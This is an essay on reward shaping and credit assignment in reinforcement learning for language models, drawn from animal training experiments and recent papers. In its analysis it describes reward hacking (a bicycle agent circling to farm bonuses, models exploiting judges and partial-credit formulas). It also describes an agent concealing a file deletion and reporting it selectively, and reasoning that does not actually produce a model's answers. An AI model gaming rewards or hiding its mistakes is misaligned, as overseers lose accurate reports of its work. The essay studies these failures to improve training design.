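Suppose a teacher wants a pupil to work for longer stretches and decides to praise about one stretch in five, comparing each with the previous 19. Then *m* is 19, *w* is 0.2, and *k* is 20 × 0.8 = 16. The next stretch earns praise if it is longer than the 16th shortest of those 19, which makes it one of the longest four of all 20. If it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in order of length, its chance of earning praise is 4 in 20, or one in five.

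The places are equally likely only if the attempts don't influence one another, the learner's ability stays constant, and no two attempts tie. When shaping works, the learner's ability doesn't stay constant. An improving learner beats its own past more than a fifth of the time, and the criterion rises as the better attempts enter the ranking. The criterion also falls if the learner gets worse, and a trainer working by hand has to remember to lower it. Ties are a problem when the measure is coarse. If a dog either touches the handle or doesn't, most of the 19 attempts score the same and the ranking means little.

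In *Shaping in the 21st century*, Galbicka describes two decades of laboratory work with these schedules and recommends them for applied settings. They would make treatment consistent across trainers while keeping the criterion tied to what each individual already does. But they need a measure that ranks all the attempts, and no obvious single number covers everything Skinner's pigeon did while learning to bowl.

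The length of the record also matters. Athens, Vollmer and St. Peter Pipkin (2007), in *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, used the method to lengthen the time four students stayed engaged with a task, and it worked best with a relatively long record of 20 observations. A likely reason is that a short record makes the criterion vary more by chance. With *m* = 4 and *w* = 0.2, the pupil has to beat the best of the last four stretches, which under the same assumptions still happens one time in five. But one time in 16, all four of those stretches are below the pupil's median, and the teacher may praise a poor one. With *m* = 19, the criterion drops below the median only about once in 450 times. However, a longer record is slower to reflect real improvement, and a study of four students is too small to show where the best balance lies.

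### How fast a pigeon can keep up

In *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues directly varied the size and speed of the steps. Their pigeons pecked at a response area ten inches wide and got grain only for pecks at certain locations. The experimenters moved those locations back and forth across the area in steps of half an inch to three inches, and gave 25 to 400 rewards before each move.

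Eckerman and colleagues found that every step size worked, and that larger steps moved the birds' pecking further. Fast changes were about as effective as slow ones, so they concluded that rapid, fairly large steps are the most efficient. Moving the pecks nine inches in half-inch steps takes 18 steps, or 7,200 rewards at 400 per step. With three-inch steps and 25 rewards per step, it takes three steps and 75 rewards, provided the bird keeps up.

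This is good evidence against raising the standard in very small steps, at least for a behaviour like this one. A pigeon that already pecks only needs to peck somewhere else, and because its pecks scatter, some probably land in the new zone straight away. The size that matters is how often the learner already meets the new criterion, and by that measure a three-inch step may be small. A model that has to find a proof it has never come close to producing has no comparable advantage.

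### Eight rollouts and one near miss

In its usual form, GRPO does more than subtract the group's average from each rollout's score. It also divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here *rᵢ* is the score of one rollout, and *r̄* and *σᵣ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Dividing by *σᵣ* puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it also has a surprising effect on near misses. The worked example below uses groups of eight, with figures calculated from the formula, not taken from a training run.

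| Scores in the group | Average | Best rollout's advantage without the division | Best rollout's advantage with the division | Each failure's advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 0s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 1 and seven 0s | 0.125 | 0.875 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| One 0.5 and seven 0s | 0.0625 | 0.4375 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a near miss worth half a point the same push as a full success, because halving every score also halves the standard deviation. Without the division, the near miss would get half the push. For pass-or-fail scores, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the general rule that when *n* out of *K* rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((*K* − *n*)/*n*). For one success in eight, this is √7, or 2.65. Programs that calculate the standard deviation slightly differently would give 2.47, but the value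 would still be the same for both groups.

A near miss worth 0.01 would also get almost the same push, with a slight difference because most programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Setting partial credit low to keep it from competing with real success therefore doesn't help in groups where no attempt really succeeds. Those groups come from the hard problems, where the model learns mostly from partial credit. The effect also grows with the size of the group. A single winner among 64 rollouts has an advantage of 7.94, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that in large groups this scaling makes the update much sharper once a success appears.

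An animal trainer might not object to giving a full reward for the best attempt so far. Skinner's pigeon got the same grain for looking at the ball as it later got for hitting it, and a percentile schedule also gives a full reward to any attempt that beats the learner's recent record. The practice becomes a problem when the best attempt so far doesn't lead toward the goal.

Once full successes appear, the formula favours them over near misses. In a group with one full success, one near miss worth 0.5 and six failures, the success gets an advantage of 2.33 and the near miss 0.90. With four successes, one near miss and three failures, the average reward is 0.56, which is above the near miss's 0.5, so the near miss gets a negative advantage.

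### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

Because a group with identical scores produces no update, the difficulty of the prompts also acts as a criterion. If a model passes a problem with probability *p*, then, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, point out, a group of *N* contains both passes and failures with probability

$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

A group of eight attempts has a 99 per cent chance of containing both passes and failures when the model passes half the time. The chance falls to 34 per cent when the model passes or fails only one time in 20, so a problem it has nearly mastered is as likely to produce a useless group as one it can hardly do.

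Both kinds of waste occur in practice. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Ministral model and tracked the groups that produced no signal. Groups in which every rollout failed were the main problem early on, and groups in which every rollout passed became more common as the model improved. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes too easy over time, and one way to raise the standard is to replace the problems the model always solves with harder ones.

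Failures that earn the same score can be quite different. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight rollouts on a problem where the model could run code. Four used up their 8,192 tokens without running any code. A fifth ran out of tokens after one failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the turn limit and settled on a program with a faulty design. Someone shaping this model by hand would probably reward those three for at least using the tool, but GRPO's update was zero for all eight because their scores were equal.

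Several methods try to make such groups useful. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) samples one more attempt by a different procedure and, if it passes the checker, replaces one of the failures with it, so that training has a success to compare the other failures with. Zhou and colleagues instead have a language model compare the attempts in pairs and rank them. To save computing, the model compares each new attempt with only the best, worst and median so far. A statistical model turns the results into scores, rescaled so that the best attempt gets 1 and the worst gets 0. On competition mathematics and programming, this beat training with the checker alone by an average of 7.6 per cent, and training was 27 to 41 per cent faster.

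The tournament resembles a percentile schedule for failures, since an attempt earns reward by beating the learner's other attempts, however bad they all are. As in the worked example, the rescaling gives the best attempt a score of 1 even when all eight are nearly worthless and the judge can barely tell them apart.

Plyusov and colleagues reduce the weight of problems that have become easy by multiplying the advantages in each group by (1 − the group's success rate) raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, a group with seven successes in eight gets an eighth of its usual weight, while a group with one success keeps seven eighths. Their main concern is keeping the model's solutions varied. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and a tenth of its solutions use an unusual method, so that method appears in 5 per cent of attempts. About 66 per cent of groups of eight will then produce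 an update without including the unusual method. They show that such updates can make the unsampled solutions less likely even as the model's overall success rate rises.

The same thing happens 45 per cent of the time in groups of two, because more of those groups produce no update at all, and about 4 per cent of the time in groups of 64. Medium-sized groups, which are what most developers have the resources to run, are the worst. With groups of eight, down-weighting the easy groups raised the average share of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once in 256 tries from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent. If training on easy problems removes rare methods, shaping has less to build on when the problems get harder, because the next approximation has to come from the learner's own variation.

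### Giving credit for nearly right answers

*Learning from Failures* (2026) points out that even when a group contains a success, GRPO gives a solution with one mistake the same negative advantage as nonsense. We can only tell how much is lost by measuring how close the failures came.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recycling Failures*, propose a measure called Near-miss@*k*. A separate model scores each step of a failed solution. Near-miss@*k* is the share of failures in which the first step it judges wrong is among the last *k* steps. For example, a ten-step solution that first goes wrong at step 9 counts towards Near-miss@2 but not Near-miss@1.

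The measure is simple, but it judges closeness by where a solution first goes wrong. A solution with a copying error in its second line, followed by eight lines of sound reasoning, counts as a distant failure, although fixing one digit and redoing the arithmetic would correct it. A solution that is sound until its last line counts as very close, even if the model cannot finish it.

Ren and colleagues repair near misses. From the failed rollouts in a group, they choose one that is largely correct and of typical length, and keep everything before the first error. They give the right answer to a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes the rest. The repaired solution goes back into the group as a success. They do this only when at least two rollouts have failed, because repairing the only failure would make all the scores identical and leave no signal.

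With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 39.2 per cent on six mathematics tests, and training with repaired near misses averaged 46.6. Replacing the whole attempt with a solution from elsewhere gave 43.4, so keeping the model's own beginning seems to have helped. Much of the gain may still come from DeepSeek-R1, which made the repairs, although a weaker repairer reached 44.6. Adding the step scores directly to the reward gave 37.7 per cent, worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, which suggests that closeness is harder to reward than to measure.

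Near misses also became a smaller share of failures during this training than with GRPO. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that training wasted less of the model's good reasoning. But their model also wrote much longer solutions. In a longer solution, the first error is less likely to fall within three steps of the end by chance, so length alone may explain some of the decline.

Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, give partial credit in a cruder way, for wrong numerical answers that land close to the right one. If the right answer is *a* and the model gives *â*, the credit is

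$$p=\frac{1}{1+|\hat a-a|\,/\max(|a|,1)}$$

One method gives a wrong numerical answer partial credit for being close. When the right answer is 100, an answer of 90 gets 0.91 and an answer of 200 gets 0.5. A model with half a billion weights was trained this way while also learning to imitate a larger teacher. Partial credit could add at most 0.10 to its reward, while a correct answer added at least 0.30. The model scored 69.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, when trained with the full method, and 66.3 per cent when trained without the partial credit. Removing the partial credit made a larger difference than removing any other single component tested.

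The formula has obvious flaws. If the answer is 30, a student who does everything right but flips the sign at the end, answering −30, gets 0.33, while a wild guess of 28 gets 0.94. Answering 0 gets 0.5 on any problem whose correct answer has an absolute value of at least 1, so a model could earn some credit without reading the question. The formula's low weight and the reward for correct answers evidently kept the model from relying on such answers in a short training run.

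It is unclear from Jha and Kumar's numbers how much partial credit itself helped. They say it raised the share of attempts earning any reward to about 55 per cent, but they give the starting figure as 38 per cent in one place and 49 in another. The losses from removing each component separately add up to 18.5 points, while removing all of them together lowers the result by only 6.7. The components clearly depend on one another, so the 3.5 points can't all be due to partial credit.

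### When partial credit discourages giving up

Another response, such as admitting that one has no answer, is sometimes better than a near miss. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) studied a task where this happens in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They made false claims by removing one condition from each of a set of true theorems, then trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples.

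For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Without "greater than 2", the claim is false, because 2 is prime but even. A model that offers 7 as a counterexample meets the remaining condition, since 7 is prime, but doesn't disprove the claim, since 7 is odd. A model that can't find a counterexample can answer NONE.

They trained one version with partial credit and another with credit only for the outcome. A readable answer earned:

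| Response | Reward with partial credit | Outcome-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every condition and disproves the claim | 1.00 | 1 |
| Meets every condition but disproves nothing | 0.35 | 0 |
| NONE | −0.20 | 0 |

The two versions solved almost the same share of 201 new problems, 50 per cent each, but failed in different ways. The outcome-only version answered NONE on 10 per cent of the problems, compared with 2 per cent for the partial-credit version. More of the partial-credit version's failures were confident examples that disproved nothing.

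The partial-credit and outcome-only runs started from the same model, which had learned by imitating counterexamples and never answered NONE on these problems. The outcome-only reward partly restored abstention. Partial credit mostly failed to restore it, but didn't cause its loss, since the model had already stopped abstaining before either run began.

The difference was much larger on true theorems, which have no counterexamples. Given prompts in the style used for training, the outcome-only version recognised about 66 per cent of the theorems as true and the partial-credit version about 33 per cent, on average over four training runs. The imitation-trained model had recognised none. The outcome-only version gave up on only a tenth of the false claims, so it wasn't just giving up everywhere. However, when the prompt asked directly whether a theorem was true or false, the gap shrank to 4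 points and reversed in one of the four runs. Partial credit may have harmed the model's response to requests for counterexamples more than its ability to recognise true theorems.

Zouak and colleagues blame the partial-credit term, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the penalty for giving up. An example that meets every condition but disproves nothing earns 0.55 more than NONE. Up to 0.25 of that comes from partial credit and 0.30 from the penalty, and either alone would reward a bad example more than an honest NONE. A third version with partial credit and no penalty would separate the two effects.

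They did reward a real counterexample far more than a near miss, but that ordering doesn't help on a problem where the model finds no counterexample. If one rollout in their groups of four gives a useless example and the other three answer NONE, GRPO in its usual form gives the useless example an advantage of 1.73, the same as a real counterexample would get against three failures. The outcome-only reward gives all four rollouts zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, which is better in this case.

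### Riding in circles

In reinforcement learning, *reward shaping* usually means adding small progress bonuses to the main reward. Unlike in Skinner's procedure, the bonuses normally stay the same throughout training, so an agent can keep earning them after they have served their purpose.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent had to learn to balance and to steer towards the goal at the same time, so they used shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology. According to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the agent earned a bonus whenever it moved towards the goal and lost nothing when it moved away. It therefore learned to ride in small circles near the start, earning the bonus on the part of each lap that headed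 towards the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, that says how promising it is. For a move from *s* to *s′*, the bonus is

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much.

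This example uses a loop through three places, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 1 and 0.5, and a γ of 0.9. The last column discounts each bonus by how late it comes.

| Move | Bonus for progress only | γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 0 | −0.55 | −0.495 |
| C to A | 0 | −0.5 | −0.405 |
| Whole lap | 1 | | 0 |

The progress-only bonus rewards every lap, while the potential-based bonus adds up to zero over a lap because it adds each place's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over a whole journey, only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ of the starting state, whatever route the agent takes. The bonus can't make a bad route better than a good one, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved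 that other kinds of bonus don't guarantee this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The result creates a problem for language models. All the rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same prompt. If each rollout gets one score at the end, potential-based bonuses add the same amount to every score, and subtracting the average removes it, so the bonuses are safe but have no effect. To speed up learning, each bonus has to be credited to the particular steps that earned it.

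Giving half a point for a near miss changes how finished rollouts score relative to one another, so, unlike a potential-based bonus, it changes what the model is training to do. Suppose a model can either attempt a full solution, which scores 1 if it works and 0 otherwise, or write a safe partial answer that always scores 0.5. If full solutions work 40 per cent of the time, they average 0.4, so the partial answer is the better choice. Full solutions would become the better choice if the model practised them until they worked 60 per cent of the time. But training makes full attempts rarer, so the model may never get that practice.

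As a rough rule for cases like this one, partial credit should therefore stay below the model's current chance of success when it attempts the whole task. Developers should raise the standard by cutting that credit before the model settles on the safe answer and stops making full attempts. Eckerman and colleagues' results with pigeons suggest that developers don't need to make the cut slowly. They can measure success on full attempts during training, but they would have to guess at a fixed schedule for reducing the credit.

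### Rewarding half-honest conduct

The same questions are harder when the behaviour is honesty. In the earlier example, an agent deletes a file by mistake, reports success, and admits the deletion only when the user asks. Developers might score a denial at 0, an admission when asked at 0.5, and an unprompted report at 1.

In a group where seven rollouts deny the deletion and one admits it, the rollout with the admission gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Each advantage applies to the whole rollout, including the earlier silence, which all eight share. Because the advantages add up to zero, whatever the eight rollouts have in common gets no net reinforcement, apart from adjustments for length. Training reinforces what distinguishes the better rollout, which here is the admission.

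A pigeon lacks this protection because the food reinforces everything the bird has just done, and nothing subtracts the average reward. A model also lacks it if developers select its best rollouts and train it to imitate them. Every example then contains the misleading report followed by a confession, so the model learns to produce both.

Comparison within a group also fails when the scoring rule is carelessly written. Suppose the rule gives half a point for admitting the error when asked and doesn't mention unprompted reports. An agent that reports the deletion at once is never asked, so a scorer applying the rule literally gives it zero. If seven rollouts stay silent until asked and then confess, and one reports immediately, the most honest rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, and training does reinforce the silence. With the full scale, which gives 1 point for an unprompted report, the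 same rollout gets +2.65.

Training can stall even with a good scale. Once the agent always confesses when asked, every rollout scores 0.5 and training stops changing this behaviour. If the agent reports errors unprompted one time in 100, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight rollouts will include such a report. The developers could sample more rollouts or use prompts that make unprompted reports more common. Otherwise the agent may keep scoring 0.5 for a long time while its other behaviour improves.

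None of the experiments above rewarded partly honest conduct. The nearest evidence is the counterexample study, where the honest response for a model that had found nothing was NONE. The model rarely gave that response when the reward favoured plausible attempts and penalised giving up. A similar problem could arise if developers scored honesty item by item, much as that study rewarded each condition met. An agent that made two mistakes and disclosed only the less embarrassing one would earn half the reward, and the update would favour selective disclosure over denial. Selective disclosure is better than denial, but rewarding it could also train the agent to choose what to hide.

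There is still a case for partial credit, because confessing to an accident when asked is much better than lying about it. If only complete candour earns anything and the agent almost never shows it, the attempts in most groups will all get the same honesty score. The rest of the reward then decides what the agent learns, and an agent that finishes jobs and keeps quiet about accidents may still score very well.

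Developers could test whether confessing when asked is a step towards honesty. They would reward only confessions that follow a question, and count how often the model reports its mistakes before anyone asks. An increase in unprompted reports would mean that partial credit is shaping the model towards honesty, while a decrease would mean that it is teaching the model to wait for the question.

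## Does it matter where in an attempt the feedback falls?

A score for a whole attempt doesn't show which part earned it. Animal trainers deal with this through timing, because food mostly strengthens whatever the animal did just before the food came. Language model training usually gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In experiments on both animals and models, learning improves when the feedback reaches the right act, though for different reasons.

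### What a delay costs an animal

Skinner's warning about one-second delays has experimental support, at least when an animal has to tell two similar choices apart. In 1948 the psychologist G. Robert Grice trained rats to choose a white alley over a black one and delayed the food by up to ten seconds. The rats waited in the same surroundings whichever alley they chose, so they couldn't see during the delay whether they had chosen well. A half-second delay slowed their learning. With a five-second delay they needed hundreds of trials, and with ten seconds most still hadn't learned after more than a thousand.

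One second is too strict as a general limit, because animals can learn simpler tasks with longer delays. Lattal and Gleeson reported in 1990 that untrained pigeons and rats learned to peck a key or press a lever without shaping, even when the food came 30 seconds later with no signal in between. In 1992 Dickinson, Watt and Griffiths found that rats pressed a lever less as the delay grew, and at 64 seconds the rats showed no sign of having learned.

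Delay causes trouble partly because the animal keeps acting while it waits. In 30 seconds a rat can press the lever, sniff a corner, groom itself and walk to the food tray. Everything it does after the press is closer in time to the food than the press was, so the food may accidentally strengthen some of those other actions.

A brief signal at the moment of the response can make up for much of the delay. In 1979 Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas had rats choose between two sides of a maze, with food a minute or more after a correct choice. Rats that the experimenters picked up immediately after the choice learned which side was correct, while rats left alone did not. A short light or burst of noise also worked. These signals followed both correct and incorrect choices, so they didn't indicate whether food was coming. Lieberman and colleagues proposed that the signal *marks* the choice in memory,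 which makes the choice easier to connect with the food later.

The timing of the signal matters too. B. A. Williams (1999) trained rats to press a lever for food that came 30 seconds later. A five-second light right after the press sped up learning. The same light just before the food made learning slower than with no light, probably because the rats connected the food with the light instead of the press.

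A dog trainer's click marks the response, but it also follows only correct moves, and the dog has already learned that food comes after it. Even so, when Chiandetti and colleagues taught 51 dogs a new task in 2016, those trained with a clicker learned no faster than those trained with a spoken word or with food alone. A trainer standing beside the dog can hand over the food almost at once, so the click has very little delay to bridge.

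### Two kinds of delay for a model

Delaying a score does not by itself change its effect on the model. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the standard update. For each token, it uses the advantage of the whole response and the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. The formula has no term for when the score arrived, so a score that comes a month late changes the weights exactly as it would have after a millisecond, provided the model hasn't been trained in between. If it has, the rollout is no longer fresh, which is a separate problem.

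For a model, the delay that matters is the number of steps that share one score. An agent may make dozens of decisions before a checker scores its answer, and that score then applies equally to all of them. This is only loosely like Grice's experiment, where the food most strongly reinforced whatever the rat did last.

Long responses also make the standard update less accurate. It adjusts each token as though the probabilities of all later tokens would stay the same. Yoon and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the resulting error that grows roughly with the square of the response's length. Their remedy also accounts for the next few tokens. Accounting for more tokens reduces the error but makes the updates more erratic, so they recommend a limited window.

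### Ten steps and one mistake

Suppose a model solves a ten-step problem on half its attempts. In one attempt it gets the first seven steps right, makes an error at step eight, and reasons correctly from the wrong result to the end. The attempt scores 0, which is 0.5 below the model's average. The chances of success in this table are invented to show how the two kinds of credit differ.

| Step | Chance of success after the step | Advantage from one final score | Step-level credit |
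|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Rises evenly from 0.50 to 0.85 | −0.50 each | +0.05 each |
| 8 (the error) | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| 9 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.05 |

Each step's credit here is the change in the model's chance of success during that step. The ten credits add up to −0.50, so they divide the final verdict among the steps instead of replacing it. Step ten has a slightly negative credit because it was the last chance to notice the error.

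The single penalty falls on seven sound steps, but this error averages out over many attempts. Suppose an opening step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. On average, six of every ten attempts that include it get +0.5 and four get −0.5, so the step's average credit is 0.1, which matches the increase in the chance of success. But the credit from any one attempt is far from that average, and the average is two standard errors above zero only after about 100 attempts. Accurate step-level credit would give the step 0.1 every time. The main benefit of finer credit is therefore faster learning, which matters most when attempts are long and expensive to run.

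Developers don't know the chance of success after each step. They could estimate it by having the model finish the problem many times from each point, but that multiplies the compute needed for every attempt. TRACE and VICT are two methods for finding out which steps helped, and both need less compute.

### Following the correct answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents, opening pages and looking for phrases in them. An attempt could include up to 60 of these tool calls. To measure progress, they use a frozen copy of the starting model and the correct answer, which they have during training. After each call, the copy reads the transcript so far and assigns a probability to the correct answer. The average log-probability per token, with its sign reversed and a small constant added, is the gap *d*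 that remains. Each call earns

$$\log\frac{d_{\text{before}}}{d_{\text{after}}}$$

A call that halves the gap gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69. A call that leaves the gap unchanged gets zero, and one that makes the correct answer less likely gets negative credit. As with the potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell, the credits for a detour cancel out, so an agent can't raise its total by adding pointless searches.

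In one failed attempt, the agent had to find the names of two fear-themed activities and give the one that came later in the alphabet. The correct answer was "Leap of Faith", and after three calls the transcript contained enough information to give it. On the fifth call the agent searched for "loft drop trust exercise", a phrase from one of its own earlier queries. The only match was an echo of that query, but the agent treated it as evidence and gave the phrase as its answer.

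| Tool call | Credit from the change in the gap | Credit after looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.47 | +1.04 |
| 2 | +0.13 | +0.54 |
| 3 | +1.49 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −2.15 |
| 5 | −4.83 | −4.83 |

The middle column is a reasonable description of the attempt. The first three calls shrank the gap to about 1/22 of its original size, and the fifth made it about 125 times larger.

Tao and colleagues smooth these credits before using them in training. A search often returns only a link, and the evidence appears when the agent opens the page, so they average each call's credit with those of the next two calls, giving later calls less weight. The last column applies their settings to this attempt, leaving out an extra share of the final result that they add to the last three calls. The averaging rewards a useful search for the page it leads to, but here it also makes the third call's credit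 negative because of the blunder two calls later.

They then multiply the credit by 0.2 and add it to the ordinary advantage. If one attempt in a group of eight had succeeded, the first call in this failed attempt would get −0.38 from the outcome and +0.21 from its own credit. The total, −0.17, is still a penalty, but a smaller one. If all eight attempts had failed, the call would get only the +0.21, so the model can learn from a group from which it would learn nothing under GRPO.

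### Tracing the checker's verdict

*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to actions using the program that scores the task. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, this program checks the purchase against the customer's requirements, such as product type, price, colour and size, but normally returns only a score. VICT keeps the result of each check. For a failed attempt, it identifies which results would have to change for the score to rise, then searches the log for the actions that determined them. It adds a correction of limited size to the ordinary advantage of those actions. If the log doesn't connect a check to any action, VICT makes no correction for that check.

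In one example from Li and colleagues, a customer asks for a men's tuxedo shirt in blue, size xx-large, for less than 40 dollars. The agent searched, opened the page of a cheap T-shirt, selected blue, selected xx-large and bought it. With one score for the whole attempt, all five actions would get the same advantage. Li and colleagues instead mark the search and the two selections as deserving credit, the click on the T-shirt as mixed, and the purchase as deserving a penalty. These signs are schematic, not measured. The credit for the two selections is also debatable. It makes sense if the agent should learn to select the options a customer asks for, but the selections brought this customer no closer to a tuxedo shirt.

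Models trained with either method scored well above those trained on the final outcome alone. The figures are percentages of tasks completed or questions answered correctly. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation.

| Method | Model | Test | Outcome only (GRPO) | With credit for single turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Qwen3-4B | Average of four search tests | 29.5 | 34.0 |
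| TRACE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average of four search tests | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| VICT | Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 72.8 | 91.0 |
| VICT | Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 56.8 | 81.7 |
| VICT | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 77.6 | 93.7 |
| VICT | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 66.1 | 83.6 |

VICT had larger gains, but it isn't necessarily the better method, because the tasks differ and its checkers divide neatly into parts. Programmers also needed 6.5 to 11.5 hours to prepare each type of task.

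The best evidence that placement matters comes from a control with the 7B model. Li and colleagues shuffled the links between actions and checks, so that the same number of actions received credit but mostly the wrong ones. Nearly all of the gain disappeared, with scores of 79.4 on ALFWorld and 67.3 on WebShop. Another version gave the credit for each check to the nearest earlier related action. It scored 88.0 and 77.1, much better than credit based on the outcome alone but worse than following the links in the log. Timing is therefore a useful clue to which action caused a result, but a developer with a complete log can do better.

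### Reasoning that nobody scores

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the reasoning.

The reasoning's causal importance is measured by cutting it off after each token and making the model answer at once. If the answer is as probable after three words as after three hundred, the rest of the reasoning made no difference to it. Sufficiency is measured by removing the answer from the reasoning and giving the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If that model reaches the same answer both times, the reasoning counts as sufficient. This test is lenient because reasoning can pass with some of its steps missing.

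They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 puzzles and other reasoning tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. In one task, the model had to carry out a series of operations on a grid of numbers. Its accuracy improved, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan in which it never worked through the operations.

The model could apparently solve some of these tasks without the reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an average advantage of 18 percentage points. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Rewarding the answer can therefore produce useful reasoning when the task requires it, but doesn't reliably do so when the model can solve the task without it.

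On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 examples of reasoning written by a stronger model, without the final answers, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 without the examples. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning, with about the same accuracy as rewarding the answer alone.

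The models were small, and the shortcuts may be specific to the puzzles. The result still matters to anyone who checks a model's conduct by reading its reasoning, because a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning produced it.

### When the teacher can no longer help

In self-distillation, a copy of the model that has extra information gives feedback on every token of an attempt. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *EOPSA* that feedback on the later tokens may help little. They were training models to refuse harmful requests, so the copy's extra information was a set of instructions about refusing.

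The *Teacher Rescue Rate* measures how often the teacher can still make a response safe after the student has begun it. The student starts answering a set of harmful requests but stops after a fixed number of tokens, and the teacher writes the rest. The rate is the share of finished responses that a safety classifier accepts. If the student writes 128 tokens for each of 100 requests and the classifier accepts 80 of the finished responses, the rate at 128 tokens is 0.80. Early in training, the rate falls steeply as the student's part gets longer. When that part is long, the student is often well into a harmful answer, and the teacher is less likely to change course.

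Cutting every response short also has a drawback. When Liu and colleagues reversed the roles and had the student continue a safe opening by the teacher, longer openings made the student more likely to stay safe. They therefore train on the longest responses the teacher can still handle. Every 50 updates, they measure how often the teacher can do so at 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens, and choose the longest limit with a rate of at least 0.75. In the run they describe in detail, the limit rose from 128 tokens to 1,024 after 50 updates.

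With Qwen3-1.7B, the adjustable limit gave an average safety score of 86.1, against 82.8 for a fixed limit of 1,024 tokens, and cut the time spent generating responses from 0.42 to 0.28 hours. The gain in safety is less certain than the reduction in time, because a fixed limit of 512 tokens scored 85.1, one point below the adjustable limit, and a fixed limit of 4,096 scored 83.5, slightly better than 1,024.

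They got a larger effect by choosing which tokens to correct. With responses limited to 128 tokens, they trained on about 2 per cent of the positions and compared three ways of choosing them:

| Positions corrected | Average safety score |
|---|---|
| Random | 80.4 |
| Where student and teacher disagreed most | 85.3 |
| Where the teacher turned towards caution or refusal | 90.0 |

In a typical position from the last group, the student's most likely next word is "First" and the teacher's is "But". The lists of such words came from a language model that had sorted examples beforehand. Many of the largest disagreements were about style or grammar, so correcting them improved safety less. Animal experiments have no close equivalent, because a trainer can't list every moment when a dog might have acted differently and pick the few that matter.

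### What finer feedback can get wrong

A judge that scores every step has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound steps, independently of one another. In the ten-step attempt above, which has nine sound steps, it will reject at least one of them 37 per cent of the time. In an attempt with 60 sound steps, the figure is 95 per cent. A checker that looks only at the final answer can't make this kind of mistake, but when a real error makes the answer wrong, it penalises the sound steps along with the faulty one.

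A judge's random mistakes slow learning but largely average out. Consistent mistakes do more damage, because training strengthens whatever the judge approves of. If a judge prefers steps that come with a long justification, the model will learn to write long justifications, whether or not they are sound. DeepSeek's developers cited this sort of exploitation as one reason they didn't use a model to judge the steps when they trained R1. The step scores that Ren and colleagues added to the reward also backfired.

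TRACE and VICT reduce this risk by keeping the final outcome in the reward, but they still depend on the quality of their step-level signals. When Tao and colleagues gave the turn credit too much weight, the 4B model's accuracy on one search test fell from 35.6 to 31.1 per cent, barely above the 30.0 it reached with the outcome alone. When they looked too many turns ahead, it fell to 28.9. The method also needs a short correct answer, so it is unclear whether it would work for an essay or a large program. In VICT, a check can credit a redundant action, and a mistake in linking the log to the checks can go unnoticed.

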